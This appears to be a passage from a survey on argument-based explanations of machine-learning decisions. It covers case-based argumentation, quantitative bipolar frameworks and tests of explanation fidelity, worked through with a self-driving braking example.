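Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016), describe a case as a set of factors, such as "pedestrian" or "short gap", with one of two outcomes. One outcome is the default, which they represent as a case without factors. Three rules determine the attacks:

- Case X attacks case Y, which may be the default, if their outcomes differ and X has all of Y's factors and at least one more.
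- X does not attack Y if a third case, Z, has the same outcome as X and lies between them (Y ⊂ Z ⊂ X). Only the closest exceptions attack.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks, because that past case does not apply.

The prediction is the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, and the other outcome otherwise. A past case can only attack another past case that has fewer factors, so the graph has no cycles.

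Suppose the default is "no brake" and the file contains three past decisions:

| Past case | Factors | Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | pedestrian | brake | the default |
| PB | pedestrian, barrier | no brake | P |
| G | short gap | brake | the default |

In a new situation with a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, every past case applies, so the new case attacks none of them. Nothing attacks PB or G, so both are accepted. PB defeats P, but G still keeps the default out of the grounded extension. The framework therefore predicts that the car brakes.

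If there is a pedestrian and a barrier but the gap is long, the new case attacks G, and PB still defeats P. Both attackers of the default are now defeated, so the default is accepted and the car is predicted not to brake.

The three cases also give the right outcome in the other six situations, so they capture the braking rule as well as the hand-drawn graph did. They need no λ node, because the default is itself an argument that past cases can attack.

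### Answering "why" with a dispute over cases

Čyras and colleagues explain an outcome with a dispute tree that has the default at its root. In a case with a pedestrian, a barrier and a long gap, the proponent first claims that the car does not brake. The opponent cites a past case where it braked for a pedestrian, and the proponent answers with one where it did not, because there was also a barrier. The opponent's only other precedent is a case where the car braked with a short gap, and the proponent replies that the gap is long here. The default outcome, not braking, holds because the proponent has answered both objections.

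When the gap is also short, the proponent can still answer the pedestrian case but not the short-gap case, and that unanswered objection is the reason for braking.

A dispute can include past cases that are irrelevant to the new one. For instance, when the gap is long, the short-gap case shares no factor with the new case and appears only so that the proponent can dismiss it. Čyras and colleagues define lean explanations, which leave out such cases. These are shorter, but an investigator who suspects that the car misjudged the gap might want the full version.

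One outcome can also have several explanations. In an example from the same paper, Bob wants to know whether £800 to £900 a month is a reasonable rent for his small room with an en-suite bathroom in an open-plan flat. The default is yes. A small room that rented for less counts against it, but two other small rooms rented within the range, one with an en-suite bathroom and one in an open-plan flat. Either precedent is enough to defend the default, so Bob could receive either explanation.

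One more case can reverse the answer. If another small en-suite room in an open-plan flat had rented outside the range, that case would attack both precedents that helped Bob, and the answer would become no. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* contains a similar legal example. Exceptions should work this way if the new record is correct, but one mislabelled record can have the same effect.

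### Why the most similar case is not enough

A simpler method would show the passenger the most similar past case. If the current case has a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, the most similar is PB, which shares two of these facts, while P and G share one each. But the car did not brake in PB, so a passenger who asked why it braked would see a precedent for not braking. The dispute tree also includes PB, but shows that it counters only the pedestrian case, not the short gap.

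Čyras and colleagues call a past case nearest if it applies to the new situation and no larger applicable case contains it. PB and G are both nearest cases. They prove that the grounded extension contains all the nearest cases. The common k-nearest-neighbours method consults a fixed number k of similar cases, so it may ignore some of the nearest ones. A nearest case may still be left out of the explanation, because a smaller precedent with the same outcome can take its place.

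If there is only one nearest case, its outcome is the prediction, whatever the default. When the nearest cases disagree, the choice of default can decide the prediction. Suppose the default were "brake" and the car again faced a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap. PB would then attack the default, no past case would attack PB, and the prediction from the same three records would be that the car does not brake.

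### What one dispute tells about other situations

Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), explain decisions with dispute trees, which mark each argument as winning or losing. A tree shows every attacker of a winning argument but needs to show only one winning attacker of a losing argument.

For the situation with all three facts, this gives a tree of two arguments, the losing default and the winning short-gap case. No past case attacks the short-gap case, so the same tree explains the prediction in all four situations with a short gap, and a reader can correctly infer that the model brakes in all of them. Paulino-Passos and Toni show that when a tree can be adapted to another situation in this way, the resulting explanation is always correct for the model.

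ARIA's reason {short gap} does not have this reach, because it is sufficient only within one contextual graph.

### When the cases come from a black box

AA-CBR usually makes the prediction itself, so its dispute trees explain its own decisions. Gould (2024) distinguishes this use from applying case-based argumentation to the output of another machine-learning system. Explaining a black box requires a case base whose outcomes are the black box's own outputs. The three braking cases meet this condition because they record what the car did.

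The decision to be explained should also be kept out of the case base. If it is included and no record contradicts it, it is the only nearest case, so AA-CBR always returns the recorded outcome. The dispute may then amount to "the car braked because it braked in exactly this situation". Without that record, the prediction can differ from what the black box did, so their agreement is a real test of fidelity.

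van Woerkom (2022) describes another way to explain machine-learned decisions by precedent, with the training data as the case law. It relies on a fortiori reasoning. If a bank gave someone a loan, for example, it should also give one to an applicant with a higher income who is otherwise identical. Each side cites precedents for its preferred outcome, and an argumentation framework represents how the citations attack one another.

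This requires knowing which outcome each feature favours. AA-CBR does not use that information, as *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) points out, so it cannot treat a barrier as a reason not to brake until a past case shows that it is one. AA-CBR is therefore easier to apply when nobody knows how the black box treats a feature, but it needs more cases to supply information that an expert could have provided.

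### The data-driven version of 2020

*Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions* (Cocarascu, Stylianou et al., 2020) extends AA-CBR to larger datasets with a method called DEAr. A program first reduces each record to a small set of useful features. DEAr then builds the graph as AA-CBR does, but lets users redefine the default case, what makes one case more informative than another, and which cases are irrelevant.

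DEAr also allows contradictory records, which the 2016 definition excludes. Such records are likely when a black box uses something that the file leaves out. Suppose the car braked for a pedestrian once and failed to brake another time, and the new situation again has only a pedestrian. The two past cases attack each other, so neither is accepted. The braking case still attacks the default, and no accepted case defends it, so the tie counts against the default and the prediction is to brake.

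The table shows F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. For the reviews, the scores are those of DEAr's best configuration and a decision tree with the same number of features.

| Task | DEAr | Decision tree | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: edible or poisonous | 97.6 | 76.2 | neural network, 61.0 |
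| Celebrity photos: male or female | 88 | 90 | nearest neighbours, 85 |
| Photos: person or not | 92 | 99 | nearest neighbours, 98 |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 73.8 | 72.5 | – |
| Product reviews: positive or negative | 79.8 | 77.0 | – |

DEAr's large lead over the decision tree on mushrooms is limited evidence in its favour, because the tree had to use 22 features that a neural network had selected without knowing which mushrooms were poisonous. The test does not show how the tree would have done with all 126 features. On the photos, where people had already labelled features such as "wearing lipstick", the tree did better than DEAr.

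Cocarascu and colleagues chose the defaults mainly for their predictive performance. For the celebrity photos, the default case was a person wearing lipstick, with the outcome "female". Every dispute about a photo starts from that assumption, which a reader might reasonably question before looking at any precedent. The researchers did not test the explanations on users, and they warn that disputes with tens of arguments may be too complicated for people.

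Later work tries to automate more of the preparation. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses decision trees to learn which past cases are relevant, with welfare eligibility as an example. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* applies language models to cases that nobody has yet divided into factors. Automating these steps saves labour, but errors can change which precedents appear in a dispute.

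### Adding support between cases

Some past cases never influence an outcome because no path of attacks connects them to the default. If the file contains all eight braking situations, this is true of three: a barrier alone, a barrier with a short gap, and an unprotected pedestrian with a short gap. In *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025) call such cases spikes and remove them by letting cases with the same outcome support one another. A case that supports an attacker then counts as an attacker too, as in the bipolar variant of ARIA.

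In their example, a new patient eats five fruits a day, exceeds the recommended calories, drinks plenty of water and often eats fatty food. The default is that a diet is unhealthy, and there are four past patients:

- fruit: healthy;
- fruit and excess calories: unhealthy;
- fruit, excess calories and water: healthy;
- fruit, excess calories and fatty food: unhealthy.

Without support, the case of the patient who drank water defeats the case with only fruit and excess calories. The fruit-only case then defeats the default, so the prediction is "healthy". The case of the patient who ate fatty food is a spike. When support is added, the fatty-food case supports the case with fruit and excess calories, so it also attacks the fruit-only case. The default is no longer defeated, and the prediction becomes "unhealthy".

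Gould and colleagues prefer this result because they see more evidence for it in the case base. But two past patients had healthy diets and two had unhealthy ones, so one side has more evidence only if the default also counts as evidence. Support ensures that every case takes part in the graph, but a reader has to follow more arrows and remember that some stand for indirect attacks.

### Arguing about objects in images

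Factors are hard to obtain from images because a single pixel means little to a reader. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to separate an image into objects and label properties such as shape, size and colour. A past case is then a description such as "large cylinder and large cube, class 0". In a small example, an image with a large cylinder counts against class 0, but one that also has a large cube restores class 0. The program excludes two other precedents because they contain a small sphere, which the new image lacks.

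The method was tested on computer-generated images, with a deliberately misleading pattern in the training set. For instance, all the large cubes in one class of training images are grey, although colour is not part of the rule that defines the class. A model that learned to rely on grey would do worse on the test images, where the cubes have various colours.

| Model, on three classes | Accuracy with the trap | Accuracy on the test images |
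|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| Case-based argumentation | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| NS-CL, a hybrid model trained end to end | 98.9% | 82.4% |

The case-based model lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that it did not depend on the trap. NS-CL still did better on the test images, and on a harder version with six classes it scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the case-based model.

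The real disputes are much harder to read than the small example. Each graph uses 300 to 900 representative cases, and several yes-or-no models work in sequence to choose among the classes. The representatives are averages of clusters, so the precedent in an explanation may not correspond to any actual image. The network can also misidentify objects, and the dispute is then about a scene that doesn't match the picture.

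Adding support as another relation between cases made little difference in this test. Removing it lowered accuracy on three classes from 75.1 to 74.3 per cent, less than the variation between runs, and none of the models selected for six classes used it. How the cases were described mattered far more: removing the step that combines properties into features such as "small metal cube" lowered accuracy to 54.7 per cent.

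### Deep Arguing

In that image method, the neural network learns to recognise objects separately from the argumentation. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) instead trains the network through the argument graph, so that errors in the final classification change the relations between cases in the graph. The graph has one target for each class, and a small set of labelled training examples serves as the past cases.

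Neural networks give every argument a base score between 0 and 1 and determine the weights of the attacks and supports. Cases support others with the same label and attack those with different labels, while the new case attacks those that the model treats as irrelevant. The program repeatedly updates the strength s of each argument i:

sᵢ ← max(0, bᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢsⱼ)

Here bᵢ is the base score of argument i, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from j to i, which is negative for an attack and positive for a support. An argument with a base score of 0.4, a supporter that adds 0.3 and an attacker that subtracts 0.2 gets a strength of 0.5. After a fixed number of rounds, the prediction is the class with the strongest target.

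Deep Arguing's accuracy is close to that of ordinary neural networks. On five of six tabular datasets, its F1 score was either higher than a comparable network's or within 1.3 points of it. On the sixth, a chess endgame task, Deep Arguing scored 75.9 per cent and the network scored 82.4. On all three image datasets, its average score was higher than the network's. An earlier argumentation model that also learned end to end could run on only one of the tabular datasets, where it scored 34.1 per cent and Deep Arguing scored 82.3.

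The accuracy advantage over a readable decision tree is more than 19 points on the chess task but less than one point on the income and brain tumour data. On those two datasets, a user would get a more complicated explanation and very little extra accuracy.

Gould and Toni keep the graphs smaller by selecting only five training examples per class as past cases. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, this still gives 50 cases and ten targets, with up to 1,770 attacks and supports between them. They acknowledge that the full graph is complex. To explain why an image was classified as a ship, they show only the ships and trucks and hide the weaker arrows. In this smaller graph, all but one of the trucks are marked as irrelevant to the new image, but only one of the ships is, and that ship was photographed from above.

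The smaller graph lets a reader compare two classes by looking at familiar pictures. However, the hidden arrows also contributed to the prediction, so the smaller graph might not produce the same result on its own. It also does not show which property of a truck made it irrelevant. In the braking graph, PB attacks P because it adds a barrier, which anyone can check in the records. Deep Arguing compares pictures using unnamed numerical features that the network has learned, so a reader can see that one picture defeated another but not what in the picture made the difference.

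## Explaining a decision by weighing its features as arguments

Deep Arguing computes a strength for each past case. Other methods compute strengths for the features of the decision itself, so that a pedestrian might count strongly for braking and a car close behind weakly against it. This is close to the most common kind of local explanation, a list that gives each feature a positive or negative score. LIME and SHAP are the best-known programs for making such lists. LIME varies the input, records the black box's outputs and fits a simple model to them, then uses the model's weights as the scores. SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. A graph of features is worth the extra work only if its arrows add information that such a list lacks.

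### A formula for strength

A quantitative bipolar framework is a bipolar framework in which every argument also has a base score, as in Deep Arguing. A common formula for the final strength is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the supporters, with strengths s₁ to sₙ, into one number:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The attackers give a number A in the same way, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. The base score b then moves towards 1 or towards 0, depending on which side is stronger:

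- if S ≥ A, the strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A);
- if A > S, the strength is b − b(A − S).

Suppose "brake" has a base score of 0.5, a pedestrian supports it with strength 0.8, and a car close behind attacks it with strength 0.4. Then S = 0.8 and A = 0.4, so the strength of "brake" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the two strengths were swapped, it would be 0.3. A second supporter with strength 0.5 would raise the original S to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the result to 0.75. If the supporters have attackers, the computation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards "brake".

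Someone has to set a threshold to turn the 0.7 into a decision, and the number is not a probability of braking. The formula also handles conflict differently from the grounded extension, where an unanswered attacker always keeps its target out. In DF-QuAD, an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 cancel out, and "brake" keeps its base score.

DF-QuAD takes the base scores and the arrows as inputs. Where an explanation method gets them depends on how much of the black box it can access.

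### The strongest feature value wins

*Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (van Lente, 2022) presents EVAX, a method designed for people without technical training that needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. Each argument links one feature value to one class, as in "short gap, so brake". The argument's strength is the share of records with that value that the black box assigned to that class.

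To explain one input, EVAX selects the arguments about the input's feature values and keeps the 20 strongest by default. One argument attacks another if they favour different classes and the attacker is at least as strong. EVAX then computes the grounded extension and predicts the class that the arguments in it favour. It uses strengths to determine which arguments attack which, but still either accepts or rejects each argument at the end.

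Van Lente tested EVAX on data about incomes, mushrooms, irises and wines, with four models for each: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network. Fidelity ranged from 86 to 100 per cent and averaged 95. Some of this fidelity was easy to achieve, because about three quarters of the people in the income data belong to the lower income group. The four models were right 72 to 78 per cent of the time on that data, so they may have simply predicted the lower group for nearly everyone.

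The wine results are more worrying. For three of the four models, EVAX classified every test wine correctly, although the models were right on only 91 to 94 per cent. EVAX therefore disagreed with these models on exactly the wines they got wrong, and people often want a model's mistakes explained.

Unless there is a tie, the strongest argument alone determines the prediction, and the counterarguments a user sees have no effect on it. This is because the strongest argument attacks every argument for another class, and no weaker argument can attack it. Van Lente found that one argument was enough to give the same prediction in all 16 tests, and took this as a sign that explanations can be short and still faithful, but the result follows from the attack rule.

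Arguments about single features cannot express that, in the braking rule, the barrier matters only because of the pedestrian. Across the eight situations, the car brakes in 75 per cent of those with a pedestrian and does not brake in 75 per cent of those with a long gap. When a situation has both, the arguments from these two features attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. EVAX then predicts the more common output, braking, with or without a barrier. Van Lente tried a version that took interactions between features into account, but it performed worse.

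EVAX can display the arguments as a dispute. It can also show only one argument for the predicted class, the one with the rarest feature value, because people tend to explain events by what was unusual. This second display doesn't take the argument's strength into account, so it may show a feature value that the black box rarely associates with that class.

### Arrows from correlations and causes

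The *Arg-XAI* tool (Bistarelli, Mancinelli and colleagues, 2023) does connect features to one another. Its arguments are feature values, ranges of values and the class to be explained. Two arguments support each other if they are positively correlated in the dataset and attack each other if negatively correlated. Different values of the same feature, such as male and female, always attack each other.

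Correlation has no direction, so the program compares conditional probabilities to remove one of the two arrows between some pairs. If A is more probable given B than B is given A, it removes the arrow from B to A. Both probabilities have the same numerator, the share of records with both A and B, but the first is divided by the frequency of B and the second by the frequency of A. The step therefore keeps the arrow from the more common value to the less common one, although Bistarelli and colleagues intend it to detect causality. In their example, A occurs in 507 records and B in 117, so only the arrow from A to B stays.

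The program then converts the supports into attacks and looks for semi-stable extensions. These are admissible sets that leave as few arguments as possible undecided, where an argument is decided if the set contains or attacks it. A graph can have several semi-stable extensions, so the program also estimates how probable each one is.

The graph for Titanic passengers had 26 arguments and 179 relations. One extension contained survival, being female, travelling first class and paying a fare of at least 10.48. Bistarelli and colleagues conclude that the passenger survived because she was a woman in first class with a paid ticket. But the same extension also contained an age of under 0.96 years, which the explanation tree omits because it has no connection to survival there. The extension is therefore better read as a set of compatible values than as a description of one woman.

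They checked this explanation against a decision tree, which also predicts survival for these values, and against LIME's scores for a 24-year-old woman in first class, in which sex and class were the most important features. Neither check measures fidelity to the black box. The graph comes from the dataset, including the column that records who survived, so any black box trained on the same passengers would get the same graph, even if it had learned something quite different.

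In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) take inspiration from Arg-XAI but use a causal discovery algorithm to find the arrows. The algorithm first connects every pair of variables, then removes a connection if the two variables become independent when others are held fixed. For example, if education affects health only through income, education doesn't help predict health among people with the same income, so the algorithm removes the direct connection between education and health. It then uses other patterns of dependence to determine the direction of some of the remaining connections.

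The program runs the algorithm on two encodings of the data and drops any arrow whose direction differs between the runs. It also requires all arrows to lead towards the outcome. It then labels each arrow a support or an attack according to the sign of the correlation, and derives the explanation from semi-stable extensions. Salgado and colleagues applied the method to data on Titanic passengers and to a diabetes dataset, and compared its explanations with those of standard methods. They report that the explanations are interpretable and show how features interact, but they warn that the arrows are only candidate causes, because several causal graphs can fit the same observations.

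Even a correct causal graph of the passengers might not explain a classifier. A first-class ticket causes a higher fare, but if a classifier receives class and fare as separate inputs, editing one does not change the other. The classifier may not use the fare at all. Anyone who can query the classifier also does not need to infer an input's effect from correlations, because they can change the input and observe the output.

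### Arguing about the scores

The method in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, makes such changes and turns the results into arguments. It starts from scores that other programs have given to the features. In each argument, the claim is that one feature's score is truthful or untruthful, and the premise is what the black box did when the method changed that feature. A failed test gives a counterargument to the claim that the score is truthful.

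The program usually tests each score by raising the feature's value slightly and then lowering it. The prediction should rise and fall with the value if the score is positive, move the opposite way if the score is negative, and stay the same if the score is zero. For text, the program deletes the word instead. In one example, a neural network gave a brain-scan report a 93 per cent probability of describing a stroke. Without the word "diffusion", the probability fell to 90 per cent, so the word should have a positive score, but two of the scoring programs had given it a negative one.

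For each feature, the method then chooses among the scores that passed. It starts with the feature whose changes affected the prediction most and never gives a later feature a larger score than an earlier one. A feature with no truthful score gets zero. The table shows the average number of untruthful scores per explanation for one type of neural network. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are scoring methods that use the network's internal workings.

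| Source of the scores | Engine wear (14 features) | Credit cards (12) | Satellite images (about 30) | Medical reports (about 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.46 | 6.49 | 20.73 | 4.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.09 | 4.45 | 18.09 | 4.31 |
| LRP | 7.41 | 4.26 | 15.35 | 4.17 |
| Random scores | 8.34 | 5.59 | 19.29 | 5.16 |
| Average of the four | 7.77 | 4.25 | 17.18 | 3.54 |
| Selection by truthfulness | 2.87 | 1.36 | 11.70 | 0.50 |

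Mollas and colleagues report 63 per cent fewer untruthful scores than in the original explanations. The method selects scores with the same test that later evaluates them, so a large reduction is expected. Even random scores can help, because the test checks only a score's sign and a random score has a fair chance of having the right one. When the researchers removed random scores from the candidates, the number of untruthful scores in the credit card explanations rose from 1.36 to 2.37.

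The test can also reject every possible score for a feature that matters. Suppose a lender's system approves applicants over 25, and the applicant is exactly 25. Raising the age increases the chance of approval, but lowering it changes nothing. A positive score fails because of the second result, and a negative score or a zero fails because of the first. (This follows the worked example by Mollas and colleagues, in which a positive score fails because one change had no effect. Their printed formula is more lenient and would accept a positive score here.)

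### Neurons as arguments

A program with access to the inside of a neural network can take the arrows between arguments from the network itself. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) does this for a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network has 20 filters between the words and the topics, and each filter responds to certain short phrases. The predicted topic is one argument, and each filter that influences it is another. Each word appears as a separate argument under each filter it influences, so the same word can support one filter and attack another.

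For a given article, LRP traces the prediction backwards and computes how much each neuron contributed to the next. Positive contributions become supports and negative ones become attacks. The size of the contributions determines an argument's strength, which is the total from its supporters minus the total from its attackers. DF-QuAD, by contrast, always keeps the strength between 0 and 1.

The graph for one article had 73 arguments. The graph for a photograph of an electric guitar had almost 1.5 million, one for each relevant pair of pixel and filter. The program shows users only the strongest few arguments, and it shows each text filter as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most. A user might learn that the network classed an article as business news because one filter responded to phrases about company profits.

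Albini and colleagues add a third relation, critical support, for a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. An influence is a critical support if the next neuron would switch off without it. This relation is more informative than ordinary support because readers can tell from it what would happen if the influence were missing.

To test whether the graphs reflect the inside of the network, they compared pairs of similar inputs, such as a sentence and a version of it translated into French and back. Even when the output probabilities differed by less than 5 per cent, the middle layer's activations differed by 19 to 41 per cent on average, so the network had reached nearly the same answer in different ways. When the activations were similar too, the strengths in the two graphs differed by 32 to 56 per cent less. Part of this agreement is built in, since the program computes the strengths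 from the network's internal values.

SpArX, by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), produces a smaller graph by merging neurons in the same layer that behave similarly, then turning the merged network into a quantitative bipolar framework. To explain a single output, it gives more weight to inputs close to the one in question. Ayoobi and colleagues report that SpArX is more faithful to the original network than existing methods. The merged network can still make predictions, so anyone can measure how much the simplification changed them, which is an advantage over hiding the weaker arguments.

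### Two agents debate an image

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) replaces the fixed graph with a debate between two trained programs, called agents. One argues for the label the classifier chose and the other for its second choice. Their arguments are visual patterns from a list learned for each class. A surrogate classifier learns to reproduce the original classifier's labels from these patterns.

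The agents take turns contributing a pattern. Each agent records a pattern from its opponent as a support if it raises the agent's own confidence in the label, or as an attack if it lowers it. The same pattern can therefore be an attack for one agent and a support for the other. Kori and colleagues compare this to two people choosing a pizzeria, where one objects to pineapple and the other likes it. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new patterns add little.

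Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animals and human faces. The surrogate, given the patterns from the debate, produced the same label as one of the original classifiers for 99 per cent of the animals and 96 per cent of the faces. LIME scored 54 and 59 per cent on the corresponding measure. But they trained their surrogate to imitate the classifier from such patterns, whereas LIME only scores regions of the image. The result is good evidence that the patterns contain enough information to recover the label, but weaker evidence that the classifier used them as the debate suggests.

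The agents agreed on only 24 per cent of the animals and 42 per cent of the faces. With a classifier trained on partly wrong labels, they agreed on 44 and 54 per cent. Kori and colleagues expected this increase because faulty labels make the patterns of different classes overlap. Agreement is therefore not a sign that the classifier's decision was sound.

Every argument in these debates bears directly on the label, so the result has the same form as a list of scores. The main difference is that an argument's effect depends on what the agents have already said. If a car has two sufficient reasons to brake, the one mentioned first may raise an agent's confidence almost to its maximum, so the second has hardly any effect.

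### What the arrows add to a list of scores

Albini and colleagues call explanations by LIME and SHAP "flat" because they connect inputs to outputs without showing what happens in between. Van Lente adds that people expect an explanation to say why one thing happened instead of another, to mention only a few causes and to suit the listener, and that arguments for and against a decision can do all three. In a user test, 72 people rated the deep explanations as giving more insight into the network than either LIME's or SHAP's. They also trusted them more than SHAP's, but not significantly more than LIME's.

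These ratings don't show that the explanations were more accurate, and a list of scores can also include a few reasons for and against a decision. If every arrow ends at the target, the graph adds little to the list. The structure matters when one feature changes the effect of another, as the barrier changes the effect of the pedestrian.

Suppose "brake" has a base score of 0.5 and the car brakes if the final strength is above 0.5. The pedestrian and the short gap each support "brake" with strength 0.8, and the barrier has strength 1. The table gives the DF-QuAD strength of "brake" for two possible graphs.

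| Facts present | Barrier attacks "brake" | Barrier attacks "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pedestrian, barrier | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| short gap | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| barrier, short gap | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both graphs explain why the car did not brake for a pedestrian behind a barrier, and so does a list that gives the pedestrian a positive score and the barrier a negative one. The graphs give different results only for a barrier with a short gap, as they did under the grounded extension. An arrow between two features therefore adds a claim, which can be wrong, about situations other than the one explained.

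How far to trust the claim depends on where the arrow came from. ARIA keeps an arrow because it helps to reproduce recorded decisions, and deep argumentative explanations take their arrows from the network's connections. An arrow in Arg-XAI shows only that two features are correlated among the passengers, so somebody would have to change those features and query the classifier before using the arrow to explain a decision. Other competitors to LIME and SHAP score combinations of features without arguments. Albini and colleagues consider these flat too, because they stop at the inputs, but a score for the combination might be enough for a reader who only wants to know that the barrier cancelled the pedestrian's effect on the decision.

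## Checking the explanation against the black box

A graph can give the right verdict on a decision but the wrong reason for it. Alcaraz's two crash-dilemma graphs, for example, were equally accurate but gave different reasons for the same choice. The problem extends beyond argument graphs. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) point out that equally accurate models can have inconsistent explanations, even when the models differ only in the random seeds used in training.

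### Three tests of a stated reason

Suppose the records also show whether the brake lights of the car in front are on, and that they happened to be on whenever the gap was short and off whenever it was long. The braking car ignores these lights, but the records do not reveal this. An attack from "lights on" to λ leads to exactly as many errors as an attack from "short gap" to λ, so ARIA may return a graph that explains the braking by the lights. An investigator can test this explanation in three ways:

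1. Agreement on this input. The lights were on, the graph's verdict is that the car brakes, and the car did brake. The explanation passes.
2. Fidelity on similar inputs. The investigator selects recorded moments that resemble this one and counts how often the graph and the car agree. They always do, so the explanation passes again.
3. Changing the cited fact. The investigator re-runs the system with the lights off and everything else as it was. Nothing attacks λ any more, so the graph predicts no braking, but the car still brakes. The explanation fails.

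ARIA already requires agreement before it uses a graph, and anyone with the records can measure fidelity, but changing a fact requires access to the system. With that access, the investigator could also measure fidelity as LORE does, on artificial moments in which the lights and the gap vary separately. The lights graph would then fail the fidelity test too.

An explanation can pass the last test even if the car's action stays the same. For example, if there is both an unprotected pedestrian and a short gap, the correct graph predicts that the car will still brake when either one is removed. The investigator should therefore compare the car's action with what the graph predicts for the changed facts, and not expect every change to a cited fact to reverse the decision.

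Alcaraz and colleagues object to explanations that consist of slightly altered inputs with different outputs. They think this approach leaves users to guess what affects the model's output and does not scale. These objections are weaker when altered inputs serve only as a check, because the graph already shows which few facts to alter.

### How 98 per cent can hide 60 per cent

A single fidelity figure for all inputs can hide failures in the situations people most want explained. For example, a file of 10,000 recorded moments might include 200 emergencies.

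| Moments | Number | Graph and car disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All others | 9,800 | 120 | 98.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

If the car braked in every emergency and at no other time, a graph that never predicted braking would also score 98 per cent.

ARIA compares the graph's output with the black box's and would reject the graph in the 80 of 200 emergencies where they differ, leaving 40 per cent without an explanation. The outputs match in the other 120, but a coin toss would match the car's output in about 100 of the 200. A match in one emergency is therefore weak evidence that the graph shows the real reason for the car's decision.

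The search does not prevent this, because each error adds 1 to a graph's score wherever it occurs. A new attack that removed 30 errors on empty roads and added 29 in emergencies would count as an improvement. One remedy would be to count each error in an emergency as 49 errors, which would give the two groups equal weight.

Measuring fidelity only on similar inputs avoids the misleading average, but the file may contain few such inputs. If the graph matches the car in all five recorded moments that resemble the one in question, its fidelity looks perfect, but a graph that matches the car 60 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of matching all five. ARIA's published figures don't include fidelity on similar inputs, because they measure accuracy on public datasets.

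### Whether the arrows show causes

Alcaraz and colleagues argue that their graphs are not only accurate but can also convey causality, which if-then rules often fail to do. For instance, a graph can show that an umbrella matters only as a reply to the argument that it will rain. In their view, this order also matters when software agents argue with one another. An agent has no reason to mention its umbrella until another has said that it will rain, and agents that ignore this waste messages answering objections nobody has raised.

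The order makes sense, but it comes from our knowledge of the weather. If a black box receives only "rain" and "umbrella" and outputs "dry" or "wet", two different graphs can reproduce it. In graph 1, "rain" attacks "dry" and "umbrella" attacks "rain". In graph 2, "no umbrella" attacks "dry" and "no rain" attacks "no umbrella". (Both leave out λ for simplicity.)

| Situation | Output | Reason in graph 1 | Reason in graph 2 |
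|---|---|---|---|
| rain, umbrella | dry | the umbrella counters the rain | nothing counts against staying dry |
| rain, no umbrella | wet | the rain | the lack of an umbrella |
| no rain, umbrella | dry | nothing counts against staying dry | nothing counts against staying dry |
| no rain, no umbrella | dry | nothing counts against staying dry | the absence of rain counters the lack of an umbrella |

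Each graph has two attacks and makes no errors, so ARIA gives them the same score. Changing facts and re-running the black box cannot distinguish them either, because the graphs give the same output for every possible input. The same is true of the two graphs for the braking rule. In one, a short gap is a reason to brake, and in the other, a long gap is a reason not to.

An experiment can show whether the output depends on a fact in a given situation. The lights graph contains a false causal claim of this kind. But an experiment on inputs and outputs can't show which fact is the objection and which is the reply. That requires knowledge of the domain or of how the system works inside. An expert who prefers graph 1 has a good reason that isn't in the records.

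*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) says that methods which treat a classifier as a black box look for possible correlations between inputs and classes. This description applies well to ARIA's attacks, because an attack fitted to recorded behaviour is a hypothesis about what would happen if a fact changed, and testing it requires changing that fact.

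### Reasons that hold whatever else is true

Testing a few changes can refute an explanation, but it cannot guarantee that the explanation always holds. Researchers who want such a guarantee look for sufficient reasons in the strong sense that we used for merging local explanations: smallest sets of facts that fix the decision whatever the rest of the situation is like. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term abductive explanation. For a black box κ, an input x and a set E of facts from x, the requirement is:

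for every possible input y that contains E, κ(y) = κ(x)

"Smallest" again means that no proper subset meets the requirement. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), abductive explanations answer "why this prediction?" and contrastive explanations answer "why not another?"

The table compares sufficient reasons under the braking rule with the sets extracted from the hand-drawn graph.

| Situation | Extracted from the graph | Sufficient reasons |
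|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, no barrier, long gap | {pedestrian} | {pedestrian, no barrier} |
| pedestrian, barrier, long gap | {λ, barrier} | {barrier, long gap} |
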